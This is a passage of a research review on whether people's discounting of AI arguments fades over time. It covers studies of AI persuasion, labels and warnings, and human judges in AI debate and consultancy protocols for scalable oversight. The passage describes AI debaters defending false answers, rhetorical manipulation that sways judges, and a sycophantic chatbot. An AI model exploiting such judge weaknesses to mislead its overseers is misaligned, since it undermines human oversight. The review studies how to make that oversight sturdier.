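In a second experiment with 624 people, the odds of a conviction were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction alone as with all four measures added. This is weak evidence, because the result only just passed a test for an effect in the predicted direction and the four groups did not differ reliably overall. The old conviction had hardly affected verdicts to begin with, so any instruction had little to correct. *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* reports experiments with 1,432 Americans, which also found no bias from earlier convictions but a strong bias from a wiretapped confession.

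Striking evidence may be the hardest to disregard. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors could disregard inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. A's story about the footbridge that rusted through in two winters would be harder for the engineer to disregard than a table of inspection results.

Jurors can also forget a judge's instructions. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions, and 25% of the jurors did not remember receiving it.

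Most of this research concerns verdicts that people gave soon after hearing the evidence. It therefore shows that people often fail to discount information in the first place, but provides little evidence about whether their judgments drift over time.

### Does a reason last longer than a verdict?

A correction that gives the truth seems to last somewhat longer than one that only calls a claim false. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, showed people headlines such as one saying that gasoline prices rose 25% in the first half of 2018. They then corrected the false headlines by repeating the false detail with a label calling it false, giving only the true detail (15%), or giving the labelled false detail followed by the true one. People rated each headline's accuracy before the corrections, immediately after them, and again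 after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

At first, the "false" label alone worked as well as the label with the true detail. A week later, people rated false headlines 0.21 standard deviations lower when the correction had given both the label and the true detail than when it had given only the label. After a month, this advantage was at least as large, and the label alone worked no better than the true detail alone. All three kinds of correction still had some effect.

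People were most likely to remember a correction if it had included both details, and least likely if it had been only a label. When they confidently recognised a correction both at first and a month later, they still rated the headline as less accurate than they had at the start. When they recognised it at first but not a month later, their ratings returned to about where they had started, whichever kind of correction they had seen.

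The true detail therefore probably helped mainly by making the correction easier to remember. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results fit this account, because belief in the claims they tested returned despite a full explanation, but hardly ever among people who remembered that the claims were false.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to debate. Corrections with both details stayed on the screen for 16 seconds in total and the other kinds for eight, so the extra time may explain some of the advantage. Also, the true detail replaced the false one without giving a reason to reject it. B's point about the sea, by contrast, explains why A's evidence is misleading, but the engineer does not learn from it how the coating affects steel. No published experiment seems to have compared a detailed rebuttal of an argument with a bare verdict and then tested people weeks later.

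A rebuttal that gives a reason is probably modestly better at keeping a claim rejected than one that only labels it false. The engineer would be better off remembering "false, because the coated bridges stood by the sea" after the debate than just "false", but could still forget both the verdict and the reason within a month.

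## Do people discount AI claims at first, and does AI persuasion grow or fade?

People often distrust AI in general but are still persuaded by particular AI messages. Telling them that an AI wrote a message usually makes it only slightly less persuasive. Refuting the message reduces its effect more reliably. Warning people that the AI is trying to persuade them has also done so in some experiments. When researchers have measured the effect again weeks or months later, most of it has usually faded.

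The size of the initial discount matters because a sleeper effect needs a discount that can wear off.

### Labels that name an AI as the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

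The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did not reduce this. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could plausibly have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference could be due to chance.

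Gallegos and colleagues' participants noticed the labels, unlike many of König and colleagues' readers, who apparently overlooked theirs. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). But the label "expert AI model" gives people only a weak reason to discount the message, because "expert" is a reason to trust it. The researchers also chose little-known policies on which people would be open to persuasion. Among participants who saw no label, 31% already thought an AI had written the message.

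Older research found similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments involving 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they changed attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's intentions.

Two experiments on correcting false beliefs had conflicting results. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no reliable difference between the labels. However, only 45% of the "expert" group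 clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that people discounted a chatbot's arguments when they thought it was an AI. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that followed the same instructions whether it was labeled an AI or a person. Belief fell by 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants saw the supposed AI as less neutral, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

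Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to work better. They suggest people may have become warier of chatbots, especially on personal matters such as health. They also excluded 87 people who doubted they had talked to a human, which could have left a more trusting group under the human label. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to the rest, so the exclusions are less likely to explain the result.

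The chatbot was right in both experiments, so discounting it helped people keep a false belief. Similarly, an engineer who distrusted every AI would discount B's rebuttal as well as A's claim.

### Distrusting an AI and still using its claims

A warning can make people trust AI less without making them rely less on what an AI has just told them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. After a one-minute word puzzle, they rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

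In the first experiment, with 603 people, the article influenced readers about equally whether its listed author was ChatGPT or a person, "Alex Kennedy". Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. The warning lowered their trust in AI, but they relied on the article about as much as people who had received no warning. Neither ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes nor a passage praising AI had a reliable effect on trust or reliance.

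The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article with invented experts and statistics. Spearing and colleagues lengthened the warning and added a refutation after the article. In the refutation, they told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and gave reasons to doubt the theory, such as its limited effect on jobs. The table compares each approach with showing people the article alone, credited to ChatGPT.

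| Added to the article | Trust in AI | Reliance on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before it | Lower | No reliable change |
| Refutation after it | No reliable change | Lower, but some influence remained |
| Both | Lower | Lower, with no reliable influence remaining |

The warning may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. It reduced reliance by an estimated 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the refutation, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The first experiment found moderate evidence that its shorter warning had no effect.

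Trust in AI is a judgment about AI output in general, but discounting a claim requires judging that particular claim. Suppose the engineer thinks an assistant is right nine times in ten, and a warning lowers that estimate to eight in ten. The engineer now expects twice as many errors, but should still believe most of what the assistant says. The warning doesn't identify which claims are false. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers became more sceptical but knew too little economics to find the flaws, which would explain why the warning helped most when a refutation followed.

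An argument can also persuade people who give no weight to the speaker's word. If A's inspections really took place, they are evidence about the coating no matter who mentions them. To discount them, the engineer needs a reason to doubt the inspections or what A concluded from them. A debate can provide both the warning that A had to argue its side and a refutation from B. Consultancy provides only the warning, unless the engineer finds the flaw alone.

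The same gap appears in conversations about personal conflicts. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real dispute. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment could not rule out that the banner slightly reduced how right people felt.

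People can recognise that an AI is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants talked with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, than people who chatted about autumn rated theirs. Their opinions still moved 0.36 standard deviations towards the chatbot's position.

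People also don't reliably notice when an AI's claims are false. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, British participants discussed political issues with AI systems or human persuaders. How strongly participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. There was no opposing persuader to point out errors, so the finding applies more to consultancy than to debate.

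### Warning people that the AI has a motive

Other warnings have reduced persuasion substantially. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may then present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked with a model that tried to change their views on a political topic. Across two experiments with 3,208 participants in total, the warning reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%).

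The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, the reverse of what Spearing and colleagues found. This may be because Orchinik and Rand warned people about a motive, whereas Spearing and colleagues warned mainly about errors and bias, although their longer warning also mentioned malicious users. A reader who expects selective evidence knows what to look for, even without knowing the subject. But Orchinik and Rand also had a much larger sample and studied conversations about contested political questions, where people may already know arguments for the other side.

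In their second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model had to argue, which is close to what a debate judge knows about A. Knowing this reduced persuasion about as much as the general warning did, so the engineer may discount A's argument only partly even if they know its assignment.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more pointed warning on 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control works as its supporters expect. Before ChatGPT argued for the view most economists hold, some participants read that its training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

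On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The warning also slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots.

DiGiuseppe and Robison analysed the conversations to see how people had resisted, and found that those who received the strongest warning wrote and argued more rather than disengaging. In Gillig and Greenwald's terms, they were counterarguing as well as discounting. This may matter later because people could remember their objections after forgetting the warning that prompted them, though DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test this.

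### When labels lower credibility, and when they raise it

AI labels more clearly affect how believable short news items seem. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether or not the headline was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling it as false lowered them by 9.33 points.

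The second experiment showed that the reaction depended on what people thought the label meant. The label lowered ratings when participants received no explanation, or when they learned that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not lower ratings when they learned that an AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Headlines offer little evidence, so people may give more weight to the source when reading a headline than when reading a full argument.

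Labels can also matter more for images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph supports a claim because it seems to record a real event, so learning that an AI made the image removes that support. Learning that an AI wrote an argument doesn't refute the argument in the same way. In *From AI labels to trust*, a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly reduce people's trust in them.

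In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that labelling health posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and misleading posts more credible. In their experiment, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight short posts, half of them accurate and half misleading. GPT-4 had written all the posts, but only some appeared under a red warning that software had detected AI-generated content. Even people with negative attitudes to AI did not always mark down the misleading posts.

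Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate AI with objectivity, which makes a false claim more credible, but also with coldness, which makes a good explanation less credible. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their first impression. Lin and Zhang had selected accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 for credibility in a pretest, and misleading posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would rate both kinds of post closer to the middle of the scale, which would lower the ratings of the accurate posts and raise those of the misleading ones.

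Labelling some content can also affect how people judge content without labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. People may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was sound. This could also happen in a debate. If the engineer's notes mark the point about the inspections as refuted but put no mark on the footbridge story, which B never answered, the engineer may later assume that the story survived scrutiny.

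Few studies isolate the effect of telling readers that an AI wrote something. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of journalism research, found only ten studies of such disclosures, and many of them also varied the author.

### How much of a discount does a sleeper effect need?

The differential-decay formula, in which the message's push M fades over a weeks and the cue's opposing push C over b weeks, gives a rough answer. At the start, the net effect changes at a rate of C/b − M/a. It therefore rises only if:

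C/M > b/a

The left side is the share of the message's influence that the cue removes at first. With the earlier illustrative values of 6 weeks for a and 2 weeks for b, that share has to be more than a third for the influence to rise. A weaker discount still wears off, but this restores less influence than the message loses as it fades, so the message's influence never rises.

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, people who received no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side. The table applies the formula to an effect of this size, using discounts from different experiments.

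| Initial discount | Influence at first | Highest influence later |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison | 6.1 points | No rise |
| 48%, as in Orchinik and Rand | 4.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 100%, roughly as with Spearing and colleagues' warning and refutation together | 0 points | 3.2 points |

The fading times are assumptions, so the figures show only the pattern. A bare AI label would rarely cause a sleeper effect, and even a good warning might produce a rise of only 0.3 points, which few experiments could detect. The risk is greatest when people reject the claim almost completely. A successful debate should lead the judge to reject it that strongly, by showing both why A made the claim and what is wrong with it.

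### What is left after weeks or months

Early follow-ups suggested that AI persuasion could last. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with a chatbot that argued against them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Boissin and colleagues describe the effect as durable.

Later studies of political opinions found more fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured opinions again a month after people talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

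Velez and colleagues ran a similar test before their main experiment. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 60% of the effect (0.101 standard deviations) remained three weeks later.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Across the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a fourth experiment, AI systems had persuaded people to give more money to a charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

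| Study | Delay | Share of the AI effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The fading seems to slow down over time. If the effect kept shrinking by the same proportion each week, about 3% would remain after five months based on the three-week result of 60%, and less than 1% based on the one-month results. Almost nothing would remain after ten months in either case. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the effect after a median delay of ten months. The studies covered different topics and people, but a small part of the effect may last much longer than the rest.

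The result on conspiracy theories may differ because the chatbot gave people specific evidence about a factual belief, rather than arguments for a policy. The coating claim is also factual, so an engineer persuaded by A might stay persuaded longer than the political studies suggest. No study in the table compared factual and political claims directly.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether repeated AI persuasion builds up. In their main experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. By the end, opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect.

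This is weak evidence about a judge who hears a sustained argument, because the chatbot raised universal basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was a week. This pattern would fit an effect that fades within days, but people chose what to discuss and when, so the comparison cannot show that fading caused the difference.

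### Why fading does not rule out a sleeper effect

If most people discounted AI arguments and then forgot why, AI persuasion should often have grown between the first and second measurements. In the political studies it fell on average, which is evidence against a large sleeper effect among people in general. But the researchers gave participants no strong reason to reject what the AI had said, so most of them had not discounted it. These studies therefore mainly measured how persuasion fades after people accept an AI's argument.

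An average can also hide a rise in persuasion among a minority. Suppose that a fifth of the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up completely rejected the AI's argument at first, but later moved 5 points towards it. They would contribute 1 point to the later average of 1.9. If the other four-fifths started at about 16 points and fell to about 1, the overall result would be the same. If half the people had behaved this way, they would have contributed 2.5 points, and the others' average would have had to be slightly negative, meaning a shift away from the AI's position. The data therefore make a widespread rise of this size unlikely, but they can't exclude one among the people who matter most for oversight, those who rejected the argument.

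A long follow-up could also miss a sleeper effect that has already faded. In the worked example of differential decay, a fully discounted message is most influential after about three weeks and loses nearly all of that influence within ten months. The measurements after three weeks and a month were better timed, but Velez and colleagues had not warned people about the social media chatbot's slant.

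The experiments that did create distrust, by Orchinik and Rand, DiGiuseppe and Robison, and Spearing and colleagues, all measured people's views in the same session as the warning or refutation, so they can't show whether persuasion later grew or faded. Spearing and colleagues' combined treatment would be the most informative to follow up, because it left the article with no reliable influence at first. Any later rise, beyond the change among people who never read the article, would be an absolute sleeper effect.

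## How well do people judge AI debates, and has anyone tested them later?

People who judge AI debates usually become more accurate after reading them, but they still make many mistakes. In an October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that 58% of judges picked the true answer after reading a debate, up from 41% before. In the main experiments, judges gave their verdicts within minutes of the last argument. The researchers don't appear to have asked them again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the verdicts last.

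### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The first clear successes came from reading comprehension. Michael et al. and Khan et al. let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, then asked the judge a question about it. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In Khan et al., human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues note that in consultancies where a person played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to point out that evidence.

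Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage it may not always have. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate has a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge checking arguments better. The debate about the coating also helps by supplying evidence, since B's main contribution is a fact the engineer did not have.

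The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began with no strong opinion on the questions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether debate still works when judges already hold firm views.

### Judges who already had a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges based on their existing views. Half accepted the scientific consensus, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for one or both sides over three rounds and could quote web pages, including misinformation that supported the false answers. The judges could ask questions between rounds.

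| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right before | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Right after | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Brier score before | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| Brier score after | 0.335 | 0.231 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the truth (0 or 1), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. After a consultancy, the judges' stated probabilities scored worse than that.

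Consultancy did the most harm when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. In 140 such sessions, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. All the judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back 51 of those who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful than the consultancy judges, which may explain part of the 10-point gap in final accuracy. In the published version of the study, which also covers claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%.

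The judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and those who returned completed an average of 8.8 debates. In the COVID-19 version, all of these sessions were about the same disease. What a judge learned from one session could have helped or misled them in the next.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues avoided this carry-over by giving each person a single debate or consultancy. They analysed decisions by 507 people on ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government had supported exploratory research but concluded that such flights were not viable.

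The judges first chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and chose again. The consultancies used a single copy.

In a different test, some people read the debate and then answered a new question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

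| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

In the ordinary debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, an imbalance too large to attribute to chance. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. People in consultancies changed their minds more often than people in debates, but in no consistent direction, and they still became much more confident.

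The judges started with low accuracy partly because the researchers wanted about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate helped the judges with false beliefs most, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evidence in this study that debate improves judgment is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differed by only 9 points, and with 80 to 90 people in each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

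Judges' confidence straight after the debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. In the ordinary debates and group discussions, 61% of judges were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only 28% of judges were that confident.

The result for related questions is less clear. For example, after the debate about bridges, a colleague might ask the engineer about the same coating on a ship. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because people did about as well on the new question (58.4%) as others did on the original one (57.6%). But 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, and the true difference between the groups could plausibly be more than 13 percentage points in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with full, partial or no transfer.

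### What voting and discussion add

The most accurate verdicts in Carro and colleagues' study came from combining the verdicts of three judges. After 216 people had judged individually, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and worked out what each group would have decided by vote. With a simple majority, 43.1% of groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

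These gains of 19 points are larger than the gain for the individual judges. Of the 216 people, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points. Majority voting magnifies such a change if it crosses the 50% line. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If p is 45.5%, the majority is right 43.3% of the time, so voting slightly lowers accuracy. If p rises by 13 points to 58.5%, the majority is right 62.6% of the time. These figures closely match the results for simple majorities, so voting probably added about 4 points to what the debate had already achieved. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

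By the same arithmetic, if the panel members' beliefs later drifted and each judge's chance of being right fell back below 50%, a new vote would be less accurate than a single judge.

Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to people or AI systems, so even if they had paid attention, they could not have correctly remembered which kind of source an argument came from.

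Carro and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI models no comparable benefit as judges in most settings, and it made some of them less accurate. Using an AI judge that can keep the whole transcript may therefore not be a good way to avoid the problem of human memory.

### Style can win votes for either side

A judge can also be swayed by how a debater argues. Liu and colleagues tested this with detective stories, in which the culprit is known and both sides work from the same facts. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

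- repeating an early point so that it colours everything after it (anchoring)
- adding length
- using technical-sounding jargon
- including logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options

The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the wrong one. Each of the 369 participants did a practice round and then judged one debate, earning a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

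The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). To calculate the shift, Liu and colleagues took the probability that judges chose side A when A used a technique, subtracted the probability that they chose A when its opponent did, and halved the result. For example, if those probabilities were 58.6% and 41.4%, the shift would be 8.6 points. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them.

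Liu and colleagues first tried their rewritten debates on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Their result therefore doesn't estimate how much rhetoric matters in an ordinary debate. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever persuades judges, so the experiment may resemble a debate between trained systems more closely than a random sample of arguments would.

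After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether either side had argued in a biased way. The 88 people who correctly identified the side that used manipulation had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have led people to discount the argument. But because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may instead have been readier to call it biased.

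Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of the techniques, but it comes from only four stories. Each story used only one speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. If speaking first does help, the advantage might change with time. In Miller and Campbell's 1959 experiment, the first of two opposing messages had more influence only after a delay.

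Good presentation may come easily to AI debaters. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes formal debates between a language model and human experts, in which raters did not know which debater was the model. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence and convincingness. The raters' own opinions also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner. An engineer who picks one debater as the better may therefore come to believe that debater's claim, even if the vote was meant only to judge the arguments.

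### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Giving judges time to check an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help them find its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were surgery, two areas of law, and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

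For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their probabilities a third time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

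GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and was no more accurate than someone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information about which answers were correct. But when they found no contradictory evidence, many people treated that as support for the answer. One participant who found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

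When GPT-4 got an answer wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of the questions it suggested would help a non-expert find the truth.

The engineer could make the same mistake weeks after a debate. If they half-remember A's claim but have forgotten B's rebuttal, they might search for coated bridges that have rusted. They will probably find some, and those pages may not mention the sea, so the search will seem to confirm the claim.

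In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with an AI model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. That half answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. According to a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. An opposing argument may therefore help judges most when the model is wrong, but this test used one argument per side and no rebuttals.

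Recchia and colleagues also question a 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who reported that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either could alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations about factual knowledge, they found that conversations averaged 4.5 turns when people ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The same pattern could also arise if harder questions took more turns. If people did mostly defer, the method would offer little protection against a model that was wrong about things they did not know.

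This affects how much weight to give debate's advantage over consultancy. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than most current AI systems, which usually try to give the right one. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten a leading model that chose and defended its own answer. Their experiments did not include multi-turn debates. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), including Recchia, study debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

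### When researchers took the verdicts

All these researchers measured judgment while the arguments were fresh, as the table shows.

| Study | Cases per judge | When judges gave their final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Several | At the end of each debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 7 consultancies, then about 9 debates for those who returned | At the end of each session, which took about 11 minutes |
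| Carro and colleagues | 1 | Straight after the debate or consultancy, or after a short discussion |
| Liu and colleagues | 1, after a practice round | Straight after the last turn |
| Recchia and colleagues | 48 over several weeks | After about 20 minutes of research on each question |

None of these researchers appears to have retested judges days or weeks after the verdict, or to have asked them which side had made a particular claim. The closest to a retest is Carro and colleagues' third round of answers, which came after a few minutes of discussion. Accuracy hardly changed, but people had little time to forget, and the discussion may have reminded them of the arguments.

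Two of the studies could easily have included a retest. Recchia and colleagues worked with the same people for weeks, so they could have repeated some early questions at the end. Rahman and colleagues called 51 judges back for a second phase and could have asked them about claims from the first. Retesting people who had judged dozens of similar cases would also have shown whether they confused one case with another. Carro and colleagues' design rules out such mix-ups, which makes the effect of a single debate easier to measure but may make judges' memories look better than they would be in a real oversight job.

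Carro and colleagues' data would be the easiest to extend now. Each judge saw one debate or consultancy, and the researchers already have the judges' answers and confidence from before and after it. They could invite the judges back and ask the same questions again. This would work only if nobody has told the judges the right answers since, and some judges may have looked them up.

### An experiment that would measure drift

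A purpose-built experiment could avoid these problems by using fictional cases with fixed evidence, like Liu and colleagues' detective stories, so that participants could not learn the answer elsewhere. Fiction would also make it more acceptable to withhold the right answer for a month. The cases could be technical, such as an invented inquiry into bridge coatings.

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

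- **Debate:** A argues for a claim and B rebuts it. Participants know that the researchers assigned the sides.
- **Consultancy:** A makes the same argument without an opponent. Participants know that a coin toss decided which side A would argue.
- **Unchallenged argument:** A makes the same argument, but participants read it as an ordinary answer from a reliable assistant.
- **No argument:** participants read only a neutral description of the case.

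The unchallenged group would show how quickly the argument loses influence when nobody discounts it, and the group with no argument would show how much opinions change by themselves. A's claim should be true in half the cases, because forgetting might also weaken a judge's belief in true claims.

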